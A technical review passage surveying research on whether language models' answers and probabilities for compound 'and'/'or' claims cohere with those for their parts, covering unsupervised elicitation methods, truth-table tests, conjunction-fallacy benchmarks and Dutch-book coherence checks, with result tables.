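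The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. If that label conflicts with another claim's label, the search chooses the consistent pair of labels with the highest score. It keeps any change that raises the total score. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, more often early on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels from the search.

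ICM did much better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, ICM was 90.9% accurate, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for fine-tuning on correct labels. On solutions to school math problems, ICM was 77.0% accurate, compared with 67.0% for CCS and 78.1% for fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favors ICM because ICM adjusts the whole model, while CCS fits only a small probe.

Most of the method's success doesn't seem to come from logical consistency. Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. But the rule was essential when the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, because without it the search nearly always gave everything the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most, and suggest that it also enforces subtler kinds of consistency that general rules can't express. None of their rules connects a compound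 claim to its parts.

Mutual predictability favors labels that follow a concept already salient to the model, which may not be the one the overseer wants. To demonstrate this, the researchers tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, including debate. It uses "coherence" to mean the probability the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of its own behaviors, rather than consistency with the rules of probability. On this account, choosing a coherent set works like a preference for simple explanations, with simplicity defined by the pretrained model. The argument relies on pretrained models being the best available approximation to the process that generates the data. If a misconception is common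 enough in the training text, labels that follow it might also count as simple.

### Recovering probabilities from activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, applied a rule of probability to activations. They asked Gemma 2 9B questions about dice, such as how likely it is to roll a 5 with a six-sided die, and paired each question with one about the complement, in this case rolling any other number. They then trained a network to compress each question's activations into ten numbers and reconstruct the activations from those numbers. When the sign of the first number, z, was flipped, the network had to produce the activations for the complement instead.

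Since z changes sign between an event and its complement, the researchers interpret it as log odds and convert it to a probability p with the logistic function. Replacing z with −z then gives 1 − p. The network's training used neither true probabilities nor probabilities that the model had stated.

On 480 new questions, the sum of the model's stated probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. For the recovered probabilities, the average difference was 0.04. It was not zero because the network's values of z for the two questions were not exact opposites. The recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. Both had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probabilities, and their average squared errors did not differ significantly. Dividing the two stated probabilities by their sum gave similar coherence without access to activations.

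Still, the result is encouraging for methods without labels. A linear probe trained on the true probabilities fitted its training questions almost perfectly but failed on the new ones, with a correlation of −0.13. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding the chain rule for "and" in future work. The chain rule doesn't assume independence, as the forum post's losses do. However, the method would have to recover conditional probabilities, which is harder than recovering the probabilities of A and B alone.

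### Stress tests of methods without labels

Most of these successes come from convenient datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built less convenient ones and used them to test CCS, PCA, and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. None of these methods reliably did well.

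Farquhar and colleagues had already identified one difficulty. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because those features are less prominent in the model. On political statements from PolitiFact, almost every method's predictions matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even though the question in the prompt was about the facts.

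CCS also got significantly worse when all the solutions in its training set were correct, but it did as well as usual or better when all of them were incorrect. Such imbalance matters for the "and" and "or" losses because joining claims at random produces unequal numbers of true and false claims. In a test on computer commands of which at least 99% were safe, no method trained on those commands ranked malicious ones well (AUROC of 0.75 or less). A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger of two models, which suggests that a few easy labels can help more than a consistency rule.

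The methods were also overconfident about claims with no objective answer. On a mixture of math solutions and political value judgments, they were about as confident about the value judgments as about the math. The "and" and "or" losses could make this worse, since they too favor probabilities of 0 and 1.

Combining CCS with labels from an easier task helped in some tests, as did combining many probes, but neither was reliable. Canavan and colleagues did not test consistency rules richer than those of CCS, so their results do not show whether rules for "and" and "or" would do better. They also warn that an overseer without labels may not notice when a method fails, because checking it requires labels.

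## Whether a model's yes-or-no answers on the whole match its answers on the parts

An overseer without access to a model's activations can still check whether its answers about a compound claim are consistent with its answers about the parts. For two claims A and B, the overseer asks four yes-or-no questions: is A true, is B true, is "A and B" true, and is "A or B" true? By the truth table, the first two answers determine what the other two should be. Only four of the 16 possible sets of answers are consistent, so a model that answered at random would pass a quarter of the time.

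Each question needs its own conversation. In a shared conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and infer later ones from them. Its answers may then agree even if it would have judged "A and B" differently if asked about it separately.

Like the consistent flat-earther, a model can pass the test with wrong answers. It can even pass by answering yes to everything, or no to everything, unless the test also asks about the negation of A.

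### Claims from a knowledge graph

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They used facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi". They made false claims by replacing the object with a wrong one, and they call each false claim the negation of the original, though it contains no "not". They then joined pairs of facts with "and" or "or".

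Each prompt contained a list of related facts from the graph, up to about 1,000 tokens long, and a question about whether the claim was correct. The models therefore only had to find the answer in the prompt. Without the list, Llama 2 7B was 51% accurate on single facts and gave the same answer to the true and false versions of a claim 97% of the time.

The researchers' consistency score for "and" and "or" claims is the share of claims where the direct verdict matches the combined verdict. For negation, it is the share of pairs where the model gives opposite answers to the true and false versions. The table shows accuracy and consistency, in percent, on facts from the Freebase graph before any fine-tuning. The first three rows show hypothetical models, under the assumption that A and B are independent and each true half the time.

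| Model | Single facts: accuracy | Negation: consistency | "And": accuracy | "And": consistency | "Or": accuracy | "Or": consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Always no | 50 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Random answers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemma 2B | 82 | 66 | 45 | 70 | 73 | 91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87 | 76 | 39 | 47 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90 | 81 | 61 | 67 | 73 | 73 |
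| Llama 2 70B | 77 | 53 | 91 | 86 | 32 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 91 | 97 | 95 | 97 | 95 |

Llama 2 7B judged single facts fairly well but was only 39% accurate on claims joined by "and", worse than guessing. The three smallest models did better on "or" than on "and", which suggests they tend to answer yes to compound claims. Llama 2 70B did the opposite, which suggests it tends to answer no. A bias towards one answer may therefore explain many of these errors better than a misunderstanding of "and" or "or".

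GPT-4o had little trouble with claims containing a single "and" or "or". Its answers to "A and B" matched its answers to "B and A" 95% of the time, and matched its answers on the parts at least as often, so the remaining inconsistency may come largely from sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o did worse when a claim contained both "and" and "or". Its accuracy was 84% on "A and (B or C)" and 76% on "A or (B and C)", and its consistency was 81% and 87%, respectively. This may be partly because the grouping can be unclear when an English sentence contains both words.

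Consistency also limits how much splitting can change accuracy. There are only two possible answers, so when the direct and combined verdicts differ, one of them must be right. On "and" claims, GPT-4o's direct verdicts were wrong 3% of the time and differed from the combined verdicts 5% of the time. If the combined verdicts corrected all of those errors, they would still be wrong in the remaining 2% of cases where the two differ, so they can be at most 98% accurate. If they corrected none, they would be 92% accurate. On "A or (B and C)" claims, the same reasoning gives a range from 63% to 89%, so splitting could raise or lower accuracy considerably.

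These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. But the tendency to favor one answer also appears in much newer models.

### Longer conjunctions

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, tested how accuracy changes as a conjunction gets longer. One of the simplest kinds of statement in their test lists memberships between sets, such as "there are sets A, B and C such that A is a member of B, B is a member of C, and C is a member of A". This example is false because memberships can't form a loop in standard set theory, but a statement of this kind is true if it contains no loop.

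An overseer can't check such a statement by judging its conjuncts separately. Each conjunct can be satisfied on its own (for example, there are sets A and B such that A is a member of B), but no three sets satisfy all of them at once. The sentence about Mia's flight to Paris had the same problem. The test therefore measures only how well models judge the whole statement directly.

The researchers wrote 5,088 statements, half of them true, and told the models to answer only yes or no. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of conjuncts for the latest version of each model they tested.

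| Model | Group | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | frontier | 100 | 98 | 89 | 84 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | frontier | 100 | 88 | 84 | 82 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | frontier | 100 | 97 | 91 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | frontier | 100 | 92 | 81 | 74 | 71 |
| Mistral Large | frontier | 99 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | smaller | 100 | 93 | 87 | 79 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | smaller | 98 | 92 | 74 | 63 | 53 |
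| GPT-4o mini | smaller | 80 | 57 | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | smaller | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Most of the frontier models of the time were almost perfect on two conjuncts and scored 71–79% on ten. A model that knew the answer half the time and guessed otherwise would score 75%. Smaller models usually fell to guessing with fewer conjuncts than larger ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten, and Mistral Large was close to guessing at four.

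Ibragimov and colleagues also rewrote such statements with a negation and "or". For example, "There are sets such that A is in B and B is in C" becomes "it is not true that, for all sets, A is not in B or B is not in C". The two statements are equivalent, but no model scored above 63% on the negated form, even when it had only two parts. Rewriting a claim to remove an outer "not" may therefore help a detector as much as shortening it.

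The models could not write out their reasoning, which would have let them follow the memberships one at a time. Models that reason before answering may decline much less, so these results apply mainly to quick, one-word answers.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a similar weakness in how models answer two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Chopin was born?" The compositionality gap is how often a model gets such a question wrong when it can answer both steps correctly on their own. The gap stayed at about 40% as GPT-3 models grew larger, because the larger models improved faster on single steps than on combining them. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning narrowed the gap. Reasoning models now do this by default, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

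### "Probably A" and "probably B"

The truth-table test works best when the model is sure of its answers, because an uncertain model may reasonably accept A, accept B and reject "A and B", as the lottery paradox shows. The benchmark by Hasan and colleagues tests whether models recognize this when the question itself expresses the uncertainty. Its 14,320 prompts involve inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Hasan and colleagues ran it on 29 models, turning off reasoning or setting it low where they could.

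One type of prompt gives the model the premises that A is probable and that B is probable, followed by the question of whether it is probable that A and B are both true. The correct answer is no, because answering yes makes the mistaken inference that Kyburg called "conjunctivitis".

Some prompts involved two people at one event, and others involved one person doing two things. The researchers also tested the valid inference in the other direction, from "probably both" to "probably A" or "probably B". The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions without a negation.

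| Model | Rejects "probably both": two people | Rejects "probably both": one person | Accepts "probably A" | Accepts "probably B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 100 | 82 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95 | 94 | 23 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83 | 59 | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 4 | 90 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 6 | 99 | 100 |
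| Average of all 29 | 52 | 39 | 85 | 89 |

On average, the models wrongly inferred "probably both" about half the time or more, though the best models almost never did. GPT-5.4-mini also did well on this inference, but it rejected many valid inferences too, so some of its success may come from a tendency to answer no.

The large drops for Sonnet and Qwen3 14B may partly reflect the wording of the test. In the researchers' example, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, giving it requires attending, so the probability of both equals the probability of the presentation, and "yes" is the right answer. If the activities were unrelated, "yes" would still be a mistake.

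Across the whole benchmark, only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions where the answer was yes and on questions where it was no. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5% on whichever of the two question types it did worse on. Hasan and colleagues attribute much of this to a fixed preference for one answer. Leaving out the negated questions raised the number of models above 50% on both types only to ten.

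Accuracy also depended heavily on how a question was negated. Opus 4.7 was 78% accurate on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 21% accurate when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". People often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, so the model may have answered a different question from the one intended. An overseer who words the negation this way may find contradictions that come from the wording rather than from the model's view of A.

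### Making the answers agree

Ghosh and colleagues tried to make models more consistent by fine-tuning them on 4,000 labeled prompts from Freebase, divided equally among true facts, false facts, "and" claims and "or" claims. The training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize inconsistency directly. They reasoned that a model that is right about a compound and all its parts must also be consistent.

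Across three small models (Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) and three knowledge graphs, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% on average, and consistency from 74% to 88%. Two of the graphs were not in the training data, so the models had learned more than the Freebase facts. However, the two scores did not always rise together:

- On "or" claims from NELL, one of those two graphs, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% while its consistency fell from 98% to 87%. Before fine-tuning, its scores were close to those of a model that always answers yes.
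- On "A and (B or C)" claims from NELL, Llama 2 13B's consistency rose from 75% to 85% while its accuracy fell from 42% to 38%.

An experiment with ordinary sentences shows the difference between consistency and accuracy even more clearly. The researchers took 800 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and wrote a negation of each. Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation 95% of the time but was only 73% accurate, so it must have got both answers wrong for about a quarter of the pairs. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 95% but consistency only to 96%, so measuring consistency alone would have missed almost all of the improvement.

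Fine-tuning also slightly raised scores on a set of science exam questions, but scores on two broader benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, fell steadily as training continued. The researchers suggest stopping after a few passes through the data.

Larger models may not need fine-tuning. When Llama 2 70B was told to answer yes if the fact was in the list and no otherwise, its accuracy on single facts rose from 77% to 99% and its consistency from 53% to 99%. GPT-4o's accuracy and consistency both rose from 91% to 98%. Much of the larger models' apparent inconsistency may therefore have come from unclear instructions. The same kind of instruction made Llama 2 7B and 13B less consistent.

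Another approach is to repair the model's answers without changing the model. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods of both kinds. One of its examples is the question-answering model Macaw, which answered yes to whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no to whether a magpie has wings. BeliefBank, a 2021 system, stores a model's answers and changes those that clash with others. To choose the changes, it uses a weighted MaxSAT solver, a constraint solver that looks for the true-or-false values that violate the least total weight of answers and rules.

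Suppose a model answers yes to A with a confidence weight of 5, yes to B with a weight of 4, and no to "A and B" with a weight of 2. A solver that must obey the rules of logic and changes the answers with the least total weight will change the last answer to yes. If A and B are both true, this corrects the model's only error. If only A is true, the original "no" was right, and the model now has two wrong answers instead of one. The answers are consistent in both cases, but the solver improves accuracy only if the answers it changes are usually wrong, so it depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

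A solver also needs the claims in a formal language, and the translation can lose information. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. A human reader concludes from "Harry read *Walden*" that Harry gained knowledge. The solver returns "uncertain" unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

Repairing the answers also removes disagreements that could have helped an overseer notice an error. An overseer who uses a solver should therefore keep the original answers and check any that the solver changed.

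## Whether a model's probabilities for the whole match those for the parts

As the lottery paradox shows, a model's yes-or-no answers about a claim and its parts can conflict even if the model is reasoning well. Its probabilities, however, should be consistent even when it is uncertain. If a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, its probability for "A and B" should be between 0.7 and 0.8. If it falls outside that range, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

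### People and GPT-4

People often fail this kind of check. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most participants thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks the rule that an "and" statement can't be more probable than either of its parts. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description can't be more likely than the second.

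People make a different mistake with "or". They tend to judge "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more probable than "death from natural causes", although both phrases describe the same event. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. An overseer who replaces a claim with a list of the ways it could be true may therefore raise its judged probability without adding any evidence. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed to explain the effect, also predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite will sum to about 1, but those for three or more exclusive possibilities will sum to more than 1.

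Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, two of the researchers who later recovered probabilities from activations, found incoherence in GPT-4's stated probabilities in 2024. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, summarize that work in a paper that both men co-wrote. Zhu and Griffiths combined GPT-4's answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

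P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

The results differed systematically from zero, in a pattern that resembled human data. GPT-4's answers to a repeated question also varied most when the probability was near the middle of the scale, as people's do. One theory of human judgment predicts this. If someone estimates a probability p by imagining n cases and reporting the share in which the event happens, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5. GPT-4 may not work this way, since answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary however they are produced.

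### Betting against incoherent forecasts

Questions about the future suit these checks because nobody can look up the answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) paired related questions, such as whether the United States and Canada would each adopt a certain kind of AI policy by 2028. GPT-4o wrote the versions joined by "and" or "or", and another model call rejected any without the intended logical form. The researchers then asked a forecasting model each question separately.

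Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by treating the model's probabilities as prices. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" a probability of 0.6. A trader could spend 50 cents on a bet that pays $1 if A happens, and charge 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if both happen. The trader is sure to keep the 10-cent difference, because whenever the second bet has to pay out, the first one does too. In their version, the prices move as the trader buys and sells, which limits the profit. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. They count a check as failed if the score is at least 0.01, roughly what a model would get for giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

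The table shows four of their ten checks. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting websites, and the second is for questions generated from news articles. The last column shows how closely incoherence tracked forecasting error across about a dozen combinations of model and prompt. Error here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

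| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | P(A and B) is within its bounds | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| "Or" | P(A or B) is within its bounds | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| Combined | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| Chain rule | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the "or" check twice as often as the "and" check. The two rules are equally strict, since the bounds on "and" and on "or" are always equally far apart for the same A and B. The combined check is harder to pass because it requires an exact sum.

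Models that were more incoherent on "and" tended to make worse forecasts, but incoherence on "or" barely predicted forecasting accuracy. Part of the relationship for "and" exists because better models are both more coherent and better at forecasting. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting error (0.55 and 0.38), so the "and" check was only somewhat more informative than a measure of the model's general capability.

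The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by adjusting its forecasts until they fitted together. They used checks based on negation, paraphrase and conditional probabilities, but not those for "and" or "or". The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more coherent on other checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass all three of those checks by answering 50% to every question. It would also pass the "and", "or" and combined checks in the table, and would fail only the chain rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. Perhaps the chain rule tracked error so well partly because it is sensitive to hedged answers.

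### Newer models on single rules

Recent models seldom commit the conjunction fallacy in its plain form, which is giving "A and B" a higher probability than A. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested for this by asking five models for probabilities on 50 items. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never committed the fallacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The paper's results by language describe the items as ten sets, so the differences between models may come from only a few violations. Across ten languages, Haiku committed the fallacy 8.5% of the time on average and Sonnet 0.5%.

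A model can satisfy this rule just by giving every conjunction a very low probability. Opus 4.6 did less well on another basic rule, that the probabilities of success and failure should sum to 100%. When Cho and Koshiyama asked separately how likely a plan was to succeed and to fail, its two answers summed to about 95% on average, and Mistral Large's summed to about 112%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism and one below as pessimism, but a model that inflated every probability, good or bad, would also have a sum above 100%.

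### Testing all the rules at once

A model may pass each separate check and still give a set of probabilities that can't all be right. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore tested whole sets of probabilities together. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

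Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided that return into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four bins can form 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave the probability of each event in a separate conversation, and a program searched for the most profitable set of bets against the 14 probabilities.

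In their worked example, a model gave these probabilities:

- z is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z is between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The last event is a disjunction of the other two. Since z can't be in both bins, the disjunction's probability should be the sum of the bins' probabilities, 0.7833. The model's answer, 0.8167, is 0.0334 too high. A trader with one unit to stake can buy a third of a unit of each bin and sell a third of a unit of the disjunction. The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If z falls between −1 and 1, one purchase pays a third of a unit and the trader owes the same amount on the sale. Otherwise nobody owes anything, so the trader makes 0.0111 in either case.

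This profit is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any single probability has to move. In the example, raising each bin's probability by 0.0111 and lowering the disjunction's by the same amount makes them add up.

The average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make its answers coherent, Mistral Small would have had to change at least one of them by about 20 percentage points for a typical stock and day. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), though several of them may have seen the real stock prices in training.

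Incoherence rose when the questions joined events with "and". Andrews and Sarkar tested this only on GPT-OSS-120B, chosen partly because it seemed especially coherent. They showed it two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, such as how likely it was that one would fall sharply and the other would rise slightly. The guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit on questions about one stock. An increase was likely because adding questions can never lower the profit. But in a separate comparison with the number of questions held fixed, events with richer logical connections still produced more incoherence.

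The prompt also had a large effect on how coherent GPT-OSS-120B's answers were. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each bin made them more coherent. Adding a recent news headline about the company or instructions on how to make the forecast made them less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. An overseer who compares two models therefore has to use the same prompts for both.

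### "Or" claims that get less than the sum of their parts

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most items, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked each model separately about each label and each pair of labels ("Is it true that the label is either X or Y?").

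Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for pairs, whichever labels are correct. The table is derived from the averages that Li and colleagues report.

| | Single labels | Sum of two single labels | "Either X or Y" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coherent model | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.761 | 0.624 | −0.137 |
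| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.238 | 0.476 | 0.435 | −0.041 |

Both models gave "or" claims a lower probability than the sum of their parts' probabilities. Qwen looks better in the last column only because its errors on single labels and on pairs nearly cancel. Its average for pairs is 0.23 too low, a far larger error than any of Jev's. Comparing the whole with the parts would have hidden most of this error. Li and colleagues could find it because the design of the items fixed the correct averages in advance, which an overseer can seldom arrange.

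Neither model showed the human unpacking effect, the tendency to judge a claim more likely when its possibilities are listed explicitly. "The label is either X or Y" means the same in this test as "the label is not Z", but both models rated the version with the explicit list lower, Jev by 0.050 and Qwen by 0.063. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, exceeding 1 as people's tend to, while Qwen's summed to only 0.71.

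Qwen's figures come from the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first token of its answer, with its reasoning switched off. When the researchers asked it to state a probability instead, its average error on claims and their negations fell from 0.293 to 0.122. They did not repeat the "or" questions this way, so Qwen's stated probabilities for "or" claims might be more coherent than those in the table.

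Probes can also produce fairly coherent probabilities. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of 12 models for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. They didn't test statements joined by "and" or "or".

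### Two routes to the same probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of whole and parts on current models. It starts from Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system that would make predictions instead of pursuing goals. As Potash describes it, the system's Predictor can estimate a statement's probability directly or with the help of a second component, the Explainer. In the second case, the Explainer proposes possible explanations of the evidence, the Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the statement is if that explanation is right, and the system averages the results.

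By the law of total probability, the two routes should agree:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

X is the statement, and z ranges over the possible explanations or, more generally, the possible values of any unknown variable. LawZero's training method penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so the routes should agree in a well-trained Predictor. If they don't, the answer depends on how someone broke up the question. Potash tested whether the routes already agree in seven current models, which have had no such training.

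In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, says that it won't. The prompt states how often careful and careless sources are right, and lists how the sources' past reports turned out. From this, the right probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The combined answer is

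0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

which is also the right direct answer. The model never sees these numbers. It has to estimate each one in a separate conversation, and Potash compares its direct answer with the combined answer from its own estimates.

Other items are conjunctions. To make them, Potash took multi-fact claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash split each one into two to five independent parts and replace every name with an invented one. For example, one claim gives the location of a publisher's headquarters, one of its authors and the subjects of that author's books. Potash excluded claims with "or", comparisons or counts and used further model checks to remove bad splits, which left 849 of 1,500 claims. The prompt contains conflicting reports about the parts, from sources of varying reliability.

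The combined answer for these items is not a product over all the parts. In half of the comparisons, z is whether one linking part is true, such as whether the publisher publishes that author. The whole claim can't be true if that part is false, so the sum reduces to the chain rule:

P(whole) = P(linking part) × P(whole given linking part)

For the publisher claim, the correct values are 0.487 and 0.939, which multiply to about 0.46. In the other half, z represents whether one of the sources is careful.

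Potash measures the gap between the two answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and a gap of 0.8 is the difference between 50% and 69%.

A gap can also come from random variation in the answers. To measure this, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If σ² is the average variance of the gap across wordings, then

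persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3

The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers. Without it, a perfectly coherent model with as much wording noise as GLM 5.3 would appear to have a gap of about 0.31.

| Model | Mean gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Mean gap on conjunctions described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
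| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.80 |

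The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the mean gap. This happens with DeepSeek, whose gap is close to zero on most items but large on a few.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap between the probabilities for the whole and those for the parts was only 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap for different reasons. GLM's gap came mostly from wording noise, so an overseer could reduce it by averaging answers to several wordings of the question. Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, so averaging would not remove it. A fixed correction wouldn't help much either, because the persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item rather than going in the same direction.

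The last column covers conjunctions whose prompts used phrases such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers. Every model had a larger average gap on these items than over all the items. They also require the model to weigh several sources, so the larger gap may not come from "and" itself. When prompts gave exact numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap on conjunctions was 0.01, but Haiku's was still 0.38.

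The conjunction fallacy would make a model's direct probability for a conjunction too high compared with the one calculated from its parts. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher by 0.22 on conjunctions with exact numbers. On conjunctions described in words, DeepSeek's tended to be higher by 0.19 and Gemini's lower by 0.32. These models therefore don't seem to share a human-like tendency to overrate conjunctions.

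Answers that used more reasoning were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the one that drew more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

Potash is the study's sole author and published it only this month. The study is small, with 95 items for the comparisons between models and just 57 for the estimates of the persistent gap. Potash also ran the models at different reasoning settings, low for Grok and high for GLM and DeepSeek. The ranking in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain, though GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

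### What a gap reveals about errors

When the two routes disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the gap limits how good the answers can be:

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the combined answer

If the gap is 0.8, at least one answer must be off by 0.4 or more. The overseer can calculate this minimum without labels, so a mismatch is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

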